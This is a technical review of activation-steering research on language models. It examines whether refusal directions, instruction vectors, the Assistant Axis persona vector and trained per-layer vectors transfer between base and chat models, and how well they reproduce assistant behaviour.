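Du and colleagues found that chat training changes the refusal direction, which appears to contradict *Base LLMs refuse too*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to the directions from two tuned versions. For comparison, Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction, the difference between average activations on true and false statements. That direction was very similar in the base and tuned models, so training doesn't change every direction this much.

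They then added the base model's refusal direction to tuned models. Each figure in the table is the share of harmless requests refused, out of 100:

| Tuned model | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

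When Du and colleagues transferred the base model's direction to the chat model, it did little in three of the four cases. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result from Kissane and colleagues, who transferred a direction from chat to base. Du and colleagues cite that result as evidence that chat-to-base transfer works.

An example with invented numbers shows how a chat model's refusal direction can work in the base model even if the base model's direction doesn't work in the chat model. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0) and the base model's is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is zero. Raising either coordinate makes the base model more likely to refuse, but only the first coordinate affects refusal in the chat model. Adding (1, 0) then makes both models more likely to refuse, while adding (0, 1) affects only the base model. In this example, chat training has narrowed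 the set of directions that lead to refusal.

The two groups' interpretations are harder to reconcile. If chat training had simply strengthened the base model's refusal mechanism in Qwen and Gemma, as Kissane and colleagues concluded, the base model's direction should work well in the chat model. But in Gemma it raised refusals of harmless requests to only 9%, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction. The length of the vectors could explain some of this gap. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, whereas Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength. If the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests are closer together, its vector is shorter and would have less effect in the chat model even if it pointed the right way.

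Chat training may not account for all of the low cosine similarity in Llama. The three directions come from the same layer but from different token positions, and the base model also had a different prompt format. For Qwen and Gemma, Du and colleagues took both directions from the last token and from matching layers, so a mismatch in position can't explain the weak transfer in those models.

The Tulu 3 model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, behaved differently from the others. The base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model prone to refusing and that the DPO used for the Instruct model may reduce this tendency. This is plausible, but the two models have different developers and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of DPO.

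### More than one way to refuse

Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along four distinct refusal directions produced different styles of refusal. Researchers using crosscoders, which are networks that identify features shared by two models or specific to one, have also found several refusal features in one chat model. A single direction may be enough to make a model refuse without covering all the ways it refuses. Adding a chat model's average refusal direction to a base model may therefore produce one general kind of refusal where the chat model would have varied its response with the request.

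Yang and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and found that its refusals depend on both the residual stream and the written reasoning. The reasoning can preserve a decision to refuse, or restore it after steering has pushed the model toward complying. A direction taken from a single layer therefore explains less of this model's behavior than it does for the chat models of 2024.

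Steering would probably reproduce such a model's refusals only if it made the base model write the kind of reasoning that leads to a refusal, and only for requests that call for one. We don't yet know whether a single vector could do this, because Yang and colleagues tested one model and didn't try to transfer its refusal direction to a base model.

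## Carrying instruction vectors from a chat model to its base model

Stolfo and colleagues computed separate contrast vectors for constraints on format, length and wording, and found that a chat model's vectors also work in its base model. For one model, they worked better than vectors computed from the base model itself. However, each vector supplies a single instruction that a researcher chose in advance, so this is weaker evidence about following instructions in general than it may seem.

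### Computing a vector for one instruction

The constraints come from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a script can check, for instance by searching a response for commas. Stolfo and colleagues pair a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus a constraint, such as that the output must be valid JSON. They run one model on both prompts, record the residual stream at the last token of each, and average the differences:

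$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the plain request and $x_i^{+}$ is the same request with the constraint added. Both have the same topic, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference. In a chat model, the last token is usually the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

To see what a vector contains, the researchers compared it with the output vectors that the model uses to score next tokens. The JSON vector raised the scores of an opening brace and "json", and the German vector raised those of "die" and "im". But vectors for leaving out a word often raised that word's score, apparently because they had captured the mention of the word rather than the instruction to leave it out. The researchers got better results by subtracting a vector computed for including the word.

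To control length, researchers used instructions like "Be concise" to compute one vector for brevity and varied its strength, instead of computing a separate vector for every possible limit. Phi-3, a small chat model from Microsoft, wrote a movie plot in 324 words without steering, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40.

### Choosing the layer and strength

For format constraints, the researchers set the strength using the rule described earlier, which brings the component along the vector's direction to its average value on prompts that contain the constraint. This was sometimes too weak for individual words, so they also tried several larger values.

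They chose each layer by its accuracy on held-out prompts. This choice is noisy because there were only eight such prompts per format constraint, so one extra success raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. To protect fluency, they also scored the text with GPT-2 and rejected layers that produced suspiciously predictable output, which usually means that the model is repeating itself. Base models sometimes produce such output without steering, so a layer in a base model failed only if steering made it more common.

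The researchers didn't steer when no layer improved accuracy. In the chat versions of Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, without a written instruction, no layer helped with 5 of the 12 format constraints: JSON, titles, a set number of sections, a required closing sentence, and a fixed choice of answers. Steering toward a title in angle brackets, for example, could produce a string of repeated brackets. The average accuracies therefore include many unsteered prompts.

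### Steering the base versions of Gemma 2

Stolfo and colleagues ran the cross-model experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They computed format vectors in both versions, including vectors for answering in a particular language, and added them to the base model. They tested each model with and without the constraint written out in the request. The base models received prompts in a plain "Q: … A:" layout, so the chat models' vectors had to work in a different prompt format from the one in which they were computed.

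The chat model's vectors improved the base model's accuracy at both model sizes and in both conditions. In Gemma 2 2B, they also beat the base model's own vectors in both conditions. The researchers report no such consistent lead for the 9B model. They discuss how the results rank but not how far apart they are, so their discussion doesn't show how much of the gap between the base and chat models steering closes. The format test has 163 prompts, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and one set of vectors could lead another by a few points by chance.

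Adding the chat version's brevity vector to the 9B base model made its outputs shorter as the strength increased. A base model often keeps writing after it has answered, so shorter output could mean a more concise answer or just an earlier stop.

We know little about how much steering lowered the quality of the base models' responses. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses with yes-or-no questions, but only for the chat models. In those models, steering without a written instruction lowered quality about as much as writing the constraint into the prompt did. Some individual answers got much worse. One story steered toward capital letters began repeating itself, and its score fell from 1 to 0.4. The base models' responses were checked only for repetitive text. IFEval's script can also pass a poor answer, since its check for sections accepts headings with nothing under them.

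### Why the chat model's vector might work better

To obey a written constraint, a model has to turn the words into an internal representation of what to do, then produce text that fits. Adding a vector replaces the first step and leaves the second to the base model. If the chat model's vector works better than the base model's own, the base model can satisfy the constraint more often than it does using its own representation of the instruction. That would mean chat training improved the first step, whether or not it also changed the second.

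The base model's vector may be weaker because the base model often doesn't follow the constraint, and averaging over prompts where it is about to fail dilutes the signal. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts may make steering less effective, but they didn't filter them out. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) supports this explanation. In three chat models, changing only where the activations came from greatly affected steering success, and the best vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce or continue the desired behavior. Whether the behavior already appeared in the text explained success much less well.

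This suggests testing whether the base model's vector matches the chat model's when recomputed using only prompts on which the base model followed the instruction. If the vectors matched, the base model would have had a good representation all along but not formed it reliably.

The chat model's vector may also work better partly because it is applied more strongly. Suppose the average component along the vector's direction, on prompts with the constraint, is 10 in the chat model and 4 in the base model. If the researchers carried over both the direction and the target value of 10, the chat model's vector would push the base model harder. Giving both vectors the same target would test this explanation.

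For a vector to transfer, its direction has to mean something similar in both models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trains steering vectors to improve reasoning, concludes that tuning largely preserves such directions. In the refusal results, however, the base model's refusal direction often had little effect in the chat model. How well a direction survives chat training probably depends on the behavior.

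### Steering compared with a written instruction

Even in chat models, these vectors are much less effective than writing the instruction in the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reran Stolfo and colleagues' code on the four chat models from the original paper and compared the method with others. The table gives the share of format constraints satisfied, averaged over constraint types. The prompt includes the constraint only in the last column.

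| Chat model | No steering | Stolfo and colleagues' method | Learned strength, one layer | Fixed vectors, every layer | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9% | 29.0% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 39.1% | 54.9% | 36.9% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 62.7% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 30.8% | 66.1% | 50.4% | 85.7% |

The unsteered models satisfy some constraints by accident, such as when a short answer contains no commas. Stolfo and colleagues' method closes about half of the gap between unsteered performance and performance with a written instruction in Gemma 2 2B, and about a quarter in the other three models. The rerun broadly confirms the original results, though the original figure for Gemma 2 2B was lower, at 30.1%.

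Some tasks are exceptions to these averages. Stolfo and colleagues found that steering alone beat the written instruction in Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B when the task was to write entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase. *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the better method varies by task. In Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun, adding steering to a written instruction raised Phi-3's accuracy from 72.5% to 81.7% and Gemma 2 2B's from 66.8% to 79.0%, but made little difference for Mistral.

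Heyman and Vandeputte traced part of the shortfall to the positions where steering acts. They measured how a written instruction changes the activations at each token of an answer, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. This makes sense for many constraints, since a required closing sentence, for example, matters mostly near the end. Stolfo and colleagues' rule instead brings the activations at every position to the same value along the vector's direction.

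The "learned strength" method in the table still adds a single direction at one layer, but a small trained function sets the amount at each token:

$$\lambda(h) = \max(0,\; h \cdot w + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned with the steering vector from answers the same model gave when the instruction was in its prompt, so this form of gated steering needs no second model. It satisfies 55% to 66% of the constraints. A trained fixed vector at the same layer satisfies only 11% to 19%, which in three of the four models is about the same as no steering. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the fixed vector, because Heyman and Vandeputte kept the overall strength at 1 for both methods instead of tuning it.

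Fixed vectors work much better when every layer has one, and in Mistral they even beat the written instruction. So these results don't rule out the claim that a fixed shift is enough, but they suggest that a fixed shift at one layer is too simple for many format constraints, and that adding a varying amount of one direction can achieve much of the effect.

All of these results come from chat models trained to respond to instructions. A base model follows written instructions less reliably, so steering might look better than prompting there, at least until the prompt includes worked examples.

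### Satisfying one constraint and following instructions

A researcher can compute a vector for the instruction to write only in lowercase in the chat model and add it to the base model, which then writes about volcanoes or tax law without capitals. The base model could evidently write this way already, and the vector makes it do so without an instruction in the prompt.

Suppose the user then asks the same steered model for an answer entirely in capitals. The vector still pushes the output toward lowercase. The researcher could swap in the vector for capitals, but then the researcher, not the model, has interpreted the request. If the user next asks for every sentence to begin with a different letter, there may be no vector to swap in. A chat model can attempt all three requests with the same weights because it infers from the prompt what the user wants.

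The same limit appears within a single type of constraint. Five of the format types in Heyman and Vandeputte's test need a detail from the prompt, such as the number of sections. A vector averaged over requests for two, three and five sections can encourage sections, but it can't specify how many a user wants. With those five types excluded, their learned-strength method at one layer beat the written instruction in two of the four models, and a version that steers every layer did so in three. Steering is therefore most competitive with written instructions when the vector can contain the whole instruction.

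Stolfo and colleagues also tested prompts that stated the constraint, which is closer to ordinary instruction following, and the chat model's vectors helped the base models there too. But the researchers still matched the vector to the constraint in each prompt, so the gain could come entirely from the vector's content, even if the base model made no more use of the written constraint.

A stricter test would use the same vector for every prompt and score it on constraints not used to compute it. For example, one could average the vectors for lowercase, bullet points, German and other constraints, which should weaken what is specific to each, and then ask the steered base model to put its answer in quotation marks. If it did so more often than the unsteered model, the vector would have made it more responsive to instructions in general. The trained vectors in *Post-training is not necessary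 for consistent assistant behavior from base models* are closer to this test because the same set is used for every request.

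## Steering base models toward the assistant persona

An assistant speaks as the same character whatever the user asks, so adding one fixed vector might reproduce that character, whereas an instruction vector has to change with the request. Lu and colleagues computed a vector for the assistant character, the Assistant Axis, in chat models and added it to two base models. The steered base models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants and less often in spiritual terms, so the direction apparently already had some meaning after pretraining. But the test covered only how the models described themselves, which is a small part of being an assistant.

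### Computing the axis

The Assistant Axis is a contrast vector between a chat model answering as itself and the same model playing other characters. Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role. The model also answered each question five times as itself, once with no system prompt and four times with prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

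Another language model judged how fully each response played its role. For the axis, the researchers kept only responses that fully took on the character and never mentioned being an AI. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of these responses to get one vector per role, dropping roles with fewer than ten usable responses. The axis is then

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

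where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, $\bar{h}_r$ is the vector for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles.

Both sides of this subtraction come from a chat model answering the same questions in the same chat format. Subtracting largely cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common, including the habit of answering at all, and leaves the difference between the Assistant and the average character. So there was little reason to expect the axis to make a base model follow instructions. The mean base-to-chat difference at least includes such habits, because it compares a chat model, which has them, with a base model, which mostly doesn't.

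### Persona space in base Gemma

Lu and colleagues also looked for the main ways in which the characters differ. They subtracted the average role vector from each role vector and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They call the result "persona space". In Gemma 2 27B, four of these directions, or components, account for 70% of the variation between roles. In Llama 3.3 70B, it takes 19 to reach the same share.

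The first component has bards, tricksters and ghosts at one end and analysts, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant is almost at the consultants' end, but it is far from both ends of each of the next nine components. The Assistant Axis and the first component have a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each chat model.

To see whether persona space exists before chat training, the researchers had the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the instruct model's responses, then repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model, and the Assistant again fell at one end of the first. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that these components were probably present in the base model and came from its pretraining text. (The paper's lists of the most extreme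 roles for base Gemma are identical to the lists it gives elsewhere for instruct Gemma, so one set is probably mislabeled. Both put bohemians and bards opposite engineers.)

The match is good evidence that chat training left these directions mostly intact. It is weaker evidence that they represent characters in the base model, which processed the responses but didn't generate them. A model could separate a bard's answers, which are full of imagery, from an analyst's dry, orderly ones by style and vocabulary alone. Wolfram and Schein found that even models from different companies tend to represent the same texts as similar, and these two models share most of their training.

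The comparison also found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the base model's vector and the instruct model's vector for every role, but this figure is less informative than it looks. A role vector is an average with nothing subtracted, and averages over any two large sets of responses tend to be similar. Suppose the part shared by all roles has length 10 and the part specific to a role has length 1. Even if the role-specific parts in the two models were at right angles, the cosine similarity would be 100/101, or about 0.99. The principal components avoid this problem because the researchers subtracted the average before computing them.

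### Steering the base models' self-descriptions

For the causal test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the matching base models. They used no chat template and gave the base models only the start of a sentence in which someone describes themselves, with no hint of who is speaking. Three openings were about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two were about traits ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am").

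For each opening and steering strength, each base model generated 400 completions of up to 512 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first summarized each completion in a few words. The researchers used the summaries to choose a list of labels, and Claude then assigned those labels to the completions. The purpose labels included mental health, coaching, religion, professional services and medicine. The trait labels were mostly broad personality dimensions, such as agreeableness, and a completion could receive up to three.

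Steering toward the Assistant changed both kinds of completion:

- Both models more often described supportive and professional work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and much less often a spiritual or religious purpose.
- Both more often gave agreeable traits, such as friendly, kind and helpful.
- Gemma less often gave extraverted traits, such as energetic, and neurotic ones, such as anxious.
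- Llama less often gave traits related to openness, such as creative and curious.

The paper plots the share of each label without stating percentages, so the direction of these changes is clearer than their size. The changes are unlikely to be sampling noise, because the three purpose openings give 1,200 completions per strength. With that many completions, a label with a 10% share would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

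Which occupations appear depends on the steering vector. When researchers steered base Gemma with the first principal component, professional occupations rose more sharply than under the Assistant Axis, and mental health occupations were less common. Religious purposes again declined. In Gemma, the shift from spiritual to professional language therefore looks more robust than the link with therapists. The two vectors can have different effects because their cosine similarity is 0.71, which means about half of each vector's squared length lies outside the other's direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate the Assistant from other characters, and steering with it gave ambiguous results.

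### Inheriting a helpful character

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis "mainly inherits" from helpful, harmless human characters in the base model and that chat training later adds associations such as being an AI. This fits the broader view in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training elicits and refines one of them. Anthropic, where several of these researchers work, says in its own summary that the axes of base and chat models "looked very similar". The paper by Lu and colleagues supports this with the comparison of persona space in Gemma, but not with a similar comparison for Llama.

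The steering results show that the base models' later layers respond sensibly to the axis, but not how much of the axis is inherited from the base model. Suppose half of the vector represents a helpful manner and half represents something that only the chat model uses. The base model would respond to the first half and might ignore the rest, and its completions would look the same as they do here.

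Tone could also explain part of the shift. Many of the role-played characters speak theatrically, so subtracting their average gives a vector that favors plain, businesslike prose. A text that begins "My job is to" and continues in that style may well come from a consultant's website. A vector computed from plain and theatrical versions of the same content would help separate tone from character. If steering with it produced as many therapists and consultants as the Assistant Axis did, the case for an inherited persona would be weaker.

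*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that pretraining forms character traits, because its base models wrote the text themselves. The researchers prompted checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B with descriptions of a person called Alex, who was, for example, cruel or kind. They kept the coherent completions that showed the intended trait and used them to compute contrast vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model's checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

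Here the vectors were transferred from base to chat. Du and colleagues found that refusal vectors often had little effect when transferred this way, so trait directions may survive chat training better than the refusal direction does. But trait directions also change during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, and humor was barely steerable even at the end. Most of the results held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors from earlier checkpoints had almost no effect on its chat version. None of the four traits is the Assistant itself, and a developer would want to suppress at least three of them. The study makes it more plausible that the Assistant draws on traits learned in pretraining, but it did not test whether the Assistant Axis does.

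### Being an AI

Some indirect evidence supports the claim that chat training adds the association with being an AI. The axis contrasts responses a model gives as itself, sometimes after being told that it is a large language model, with responses that never mention being an AI. If the base models already linked this direction strongly to AI, adding it should have caused some of them to generate text that introduced the speaker as an AI. Lu and colleagues report that the text gave human occupations instead.

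However, the researchers didn't measure how often the base models claimed to be an AI. They had no label for such claims, so a completion such as "My job is to answer questions as an AI" would have been labeled "other" or given an ill-fitting occupation. They chose the labels after summarizing the completions and would probably have noticed if AI speakers had been common, so a large effect is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

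The openings also make a human speaker more likely. People write "I would describe myself as" in job applications and on dating sites, and a base model will tend to continue accordingly. An opening from a conversation with a computer program might have given a different result, especially if the pretraining data contained chatbot transcripts. Base models can be pushed into this role, since the trained vectors in *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* make Qwen3-4B-Base consistently refer to itself as an AI assistant. Chat training may therefore have attached an existing idea of an AI speaker to the Assistant Axis instead of creating it.

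### Self-description and assistant behavior

The experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap between base and chat model behavior steering closes. Lu and colleagues didn't score the steered base models on following instructions or refusing harmful requests, and their self-description test has no chat-model score for comparison. A base model that describes itself as a friendly consultant may still respond to a question by writing more questions instead of answering it.

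In chat models given role-play prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, steering along the axis toward the Assistant made such answers less common, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, so adding the axis to a base model would probably not substitute for adding the refusal direction.

Lu and colleagues also think that a single linear direction probably doesn't capture the whole Assistant persona, and that the weights probably encode some aspects of it that don't appear explicitly in the activations. A chat model stays near the Assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding, but drifts away when users confide emotional troubles or press it about its own nature.

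## Training a small set of vectors to turn a base model into an assistant

The vectors described so far are average differences between two sets of activations, which may not be the best fixed shifts. Gradient descent can search for better ones. In *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong user called Eriskii trained vectors this way for Qwen3-4B-Base. The steered model answered questions, called itself an AI assistant and ended its turns much more often than the unsteered model did. Each layer has its own vectors, and they don't vary with the conversation, so this is the most direct test so far of the claim that a fixed shift is enough. But one person ran it on one small model, with a rough evaluation.

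Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, explain why a vector computed from activation differences can fail to steer a model. One common method appends each answer, "(A)" or "(B)", to a two-choice question and takes the difference between the activations at the two letters. But the model may not tend to act on the appended answer. One question asked whether to keep buried gold without telling the authorities. The researchers appended the option to keep it and added a wealth-seeking vector, but Llama 2 7B Chat still wrote that it couldn't recommend claiming the wealth. So they trained a vector to make the wanted response more probable and the unwanted one less probable. Eriskii used a simpler objective, which only makes example conversations more probable.

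### Training the vectors

Qwen3-4B-Base has 36 layers, and its residual stream has 2,560 entries. One vector per layer gives 36 × 2,560 = 92,160 trainable numbers, and three per layer give 108 × 2,560 = 276,480. The larger set is about 0.007% of the model's roughly four billion parameters, which stay frozen. Training took between 15 minutes and about three hours on a consumer graphics card.

Eriskii minimized the usual language-modeling loss plus a penalty on the size of the vectors. In its standard form, this is

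$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_j |v_j|^2$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the steered model gives to the actual next token $x_t$ of a conversation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term falls as the steered model predicts the conversations better, and the second keeps the vectors short. In two runs, Eriskii fixed every vector's length at 1 instead, which typically worked worse.

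The conversations come from the supervised fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, a family of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI. The post's title should therefore be read narrowly, since the experiment leaves the weights unchanged but still trains on the kind of data developers use to make chat models.

Two aspects of the training may have made it harder for the model to learn when to stop. The loss covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's, so the vectors had to help predict both. Memory also limited Eriskii to sequences of 256 tokens. If the training code cut longer conversations at that point, it would have removed the end of many long answers, along with the token that marks it.

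### One vector per layer or three

Each transformer layer runs attention, then an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. In the three-vector runs, Eriskii added one vector after attention, one after the MLP and one at the end of the layer. In the best runs, three vectors scored 0.5 points higher than a single vector at the end of the layer.

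The last two vectors became nearly redundant as the data grew, probably because the only operation between them is an addition. If $h$ is the residual stream and $m$ is the MLP's output, adding a vector $v$ to either one gives the same sum, since $(m + v) + h = m + (h + v)$. Three vectors per layer therefore have only as many degrees of freedom as two, or 184,320 in total.

The duplicate could still matter because it weakens the penalty. Splitting a vector of length 1 into two equal halves cuts its contribution to the sum of squares from 1 to ¼ + ¼ = ½. The three-vector runs could therefore steer harder for the same penalty, and at least one of them, run 6, improved when Eriskii raised its strength further. Some of the 0.5 points may come from stronger steering.

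### The eleven runs

| Run | Conversations | Control on vector length | Vectors per layer | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | Penalty 0.002 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5,000 | Fixed at 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 20,000 | Penalty 0.0008 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 20,000 | Fixed at 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,250 | Penalty 0.002 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1,250 | Penalty 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 20,000 | Penalty 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
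| 8 | 20,000, shuffled | Penalty 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 100 | Penalty 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | Penalty 0.002 | 3 | 15 |
| 11 | 1,250 | Penalty 0.0000001 | 3 | 5 |

Runs 4 and 11 produced gibberish, so Eriskii didn't evaluate them. Run 11 had almost no penalty and started from values 100 times larger than the other runs did, so either change could have caused its gibberish.

Run 10 is the most interesting run for judging what pretraining supplies. Its 100 conversations, capped at 256 tokens each, contain at most 25,600 tokens, or about one for every eleven trainable numbers. With so little data, the vectors could easily have memorized the examples and failed on everything else. Run 10 still scored well enough that Eriskii felt the need to say that run 6 was generally better in practice. A hundred conversations can't teach a model much about answering questions in general, so most of that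 ability must already have been in the base model.

The vectors trained on 20,000 conversations scored lower than those trained on fewer, and were worse at ending turns. Eriskii suspects that too much of their limited capacity went to predicting users' messages, which are harder to predict than an assistant's. Differences within the data are another possible cause. Eriskii noticed only after training that conversations 1,250 to 5,000 had more messages, shorter user messages and longer answers than the later ones, but shuffling the data didn't noticeably improve the results. Repeating the runs with a loss on the assistant's messages alone would test the first explanation.

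### How the steered models scored

Eriskii tested each set of vectors on 25 tasks, many of them short conversations. In one, the user asks for the capital of France, then for more about its history, then for its current population. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded four qualities: following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending turns properly. The test program stopped a conversation early if the model began writing the user's next message, and overrode the grade if this happened on the first message.

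According to the post, the best steered models approach the instruct version of Qwen3-4B on this test, and their main weakness is ending turns. The scores for the base, steered and instruct models appear only in a chart, so we can't say precisely how much of the gap steering closes. Eriskii advises readers to take the scores with "a small grain of salt", because they don't always match the experience of talking to the models. With 25 tasks and one run per setup, small differences between runs could easily be noise.

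The tasks are also fairly easy, and an unsteered base model could do some of them with a suitable prompt. The test therefore can't show whether steering would recover the instruct model's performance on harder instructions, such as ones that combine several constraints on form.

None of the four grades measures refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained fixed shift can make a model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A steered model could get full marks for helpfulness even if it helped with every harmful request, and it would lose marks for refusing harmless requests only if the tasks happened to trigger those refusals.

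### Ending turns

The steered models still failed to end some turns, especially in long conversations and when the user's messages were repetitive, such as a series of arithmetic operations. In less repetitive conversations, run 6 at 1.5 times its trained strength typically went six to eight exchanges before generating extra turns.

A small, constant failure rate would look much like a sudden breakdown after seven exchanges. A model that ends each turn correctly 90% of the time gets through seven turns about 48% of the time, and one that does so 99% of the time gets through them about 93% of the time. Steering could therefore produce the right behavior on most turns and still give an assistant that people would find unreliable. Repetition may raise the failure rate because it makes the user's next message easy to predict, so a model trained on running text is more likely to write it.

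A developer could hide the problem by stopping generation whenever the model writes the user's label. Eriskii chose not to, because part of the aim was to see whether a base model could handle turns by itself.

The effects of changing the vectors' strength suggest why it is difficult to make the model end its turns using a fixed vector. At a strength of −1, which reverses the vectors, the model still produced conversation but rarely produced the end token. At about 3, it tended to write in Spanish. Its answers were coherent at the lower strengths that produced Spanish, but at the higher ones it wrote almost the same text whatever the user had written. Past about 4, it ended its turn immediately.

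An assistant should produce the end token once, when the answer is complete, but the vectors push toward it at every position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model's log-odds of ending are −2 after a complete answer and −12 in the middle of one, and that steering at strength 1 adds 4 everywhere:

| Strength | Ends after a complete answer | Ends at any given token in mid-answer |
|---|---|---|
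| −1 | 0.2% | almost never |
| 0 | 12% | almost never |
| 1 | 88% | 0.03% |
| 4 | almost always | 98% |

This simple model matches the pattern at −1 and 4, though it doesn't explain the Spanish. As with refusal, the fixed shift depends on a distinction the base model already makes, here between complete and incomplete answers.

If the model still produces conversation at −1, when the vectors point the opposite way, the layout of the prompt probably accounts for much of the conversational form. The vectors may then contribute most clearly to turn-taking, which is only part of turning a base model into an assistant.

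### Small vectors and large activation differences

In most runs, the vectors were about 0.5 long in the early layers and shorter in later ones. The difference between the base and instruct models' activations was far larger, at roughly 400 to 1,000 after the first five layers. Even if all 36 vectors had length 0.5 and pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of only 18, or 54 with three vectors per layer. Eriskii concludes that steering and chat training probably work through very different mechanisms.

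The measurements show that a vector can produce much of an assistant's behavior without matching the mean base-to-chat difference. They are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because they compare what steering adds with the difference that chat training eventually produces. Later layers could amplify the added vectors into a much larger change. A fairer comparison, which the post doesn't report, would run the base model with and without steering, subtract the activations, and check whether this difference resembles the one between the base and instruct models.

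A vector's length is also a poor measure of its effect. Layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so a vector of length 0.5 has a much larger effect where the stream is small, as it usually is in the earliest layers. In the two runs that trained three vectors per layer on 20,000 conversations, the attention vector was much longer in layer 1 than in other layers, which would fit with early steering being especially useful. Steering only the first five layers would be an easy test of this.

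The length of 0.5 may come from the vectors' starting values rather than from training. Eriskii started most runs at a scale of 0.01. If that is the standard deviation of each random starting value, a vector with 2,560 entries begins with a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{2560} \approx 0.51$. Training may have changed the directions of the early vectors but barely changed their lengths. On the same assumption, the vectors in run 11 began with a length of about 51, and the tiny penalty would have done little to shrink them. That could explain the gibberish. Cao and colleagues started their vector at zero, as did *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, which trained a single vector at one layer by rewarding correct answers to math problems. Starting at zero would make the lengths in Eriskii's experiment easier to interpret.

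### Is there one assistant vector?

Eriskii also suggests that gradient descent reliably finds a relatively low-dimensional "assistant vector", because runs with different amounts of data reached similar solutions. The evidence is indirect. Most runs had similar patterns of vector length across layers, but the starting values could partly explain this. The token closest to the vector differed between runs. In many layers it was "user" with 1,250 or 5,000 conversations, but "assistant" with 20,000. Cosine similarities between vectors from different runs would test the claim directly, but the post doesn't give any.

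More than one set of vectors may turn a base model into an assistant. Another LessWrong user, jacob g w, reports that one language model can have multiple steering vectors that activate very similar behaviors. If the same is true of assistant behavior, finding one set that works doesn't identify the change that chat training made.

A related objection, raised about other trained vectors, is that gradient descent can push activations to values that no ordinary text produces. The resulting behavior may depend on parts of the network that don't normally interact in that way. A trained vector then shows what the network can do under intervention, which may differ from how a chat model does it. The Spanish output is a mild example. Spanish has no obvious connection to acting like an assistant, so the vectors evidently affect more than the behavior Eriskii wanted.

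### A reasoning vector trained on one prompt

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, trained vectors without any target text, and so without example conversations showing how an assistant behaves. They trained vectors of a fixed length at an early layer to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. The idea is that most directions have little effect on later layers, so a short vector with a large effect probably corresponds to something the network uses.

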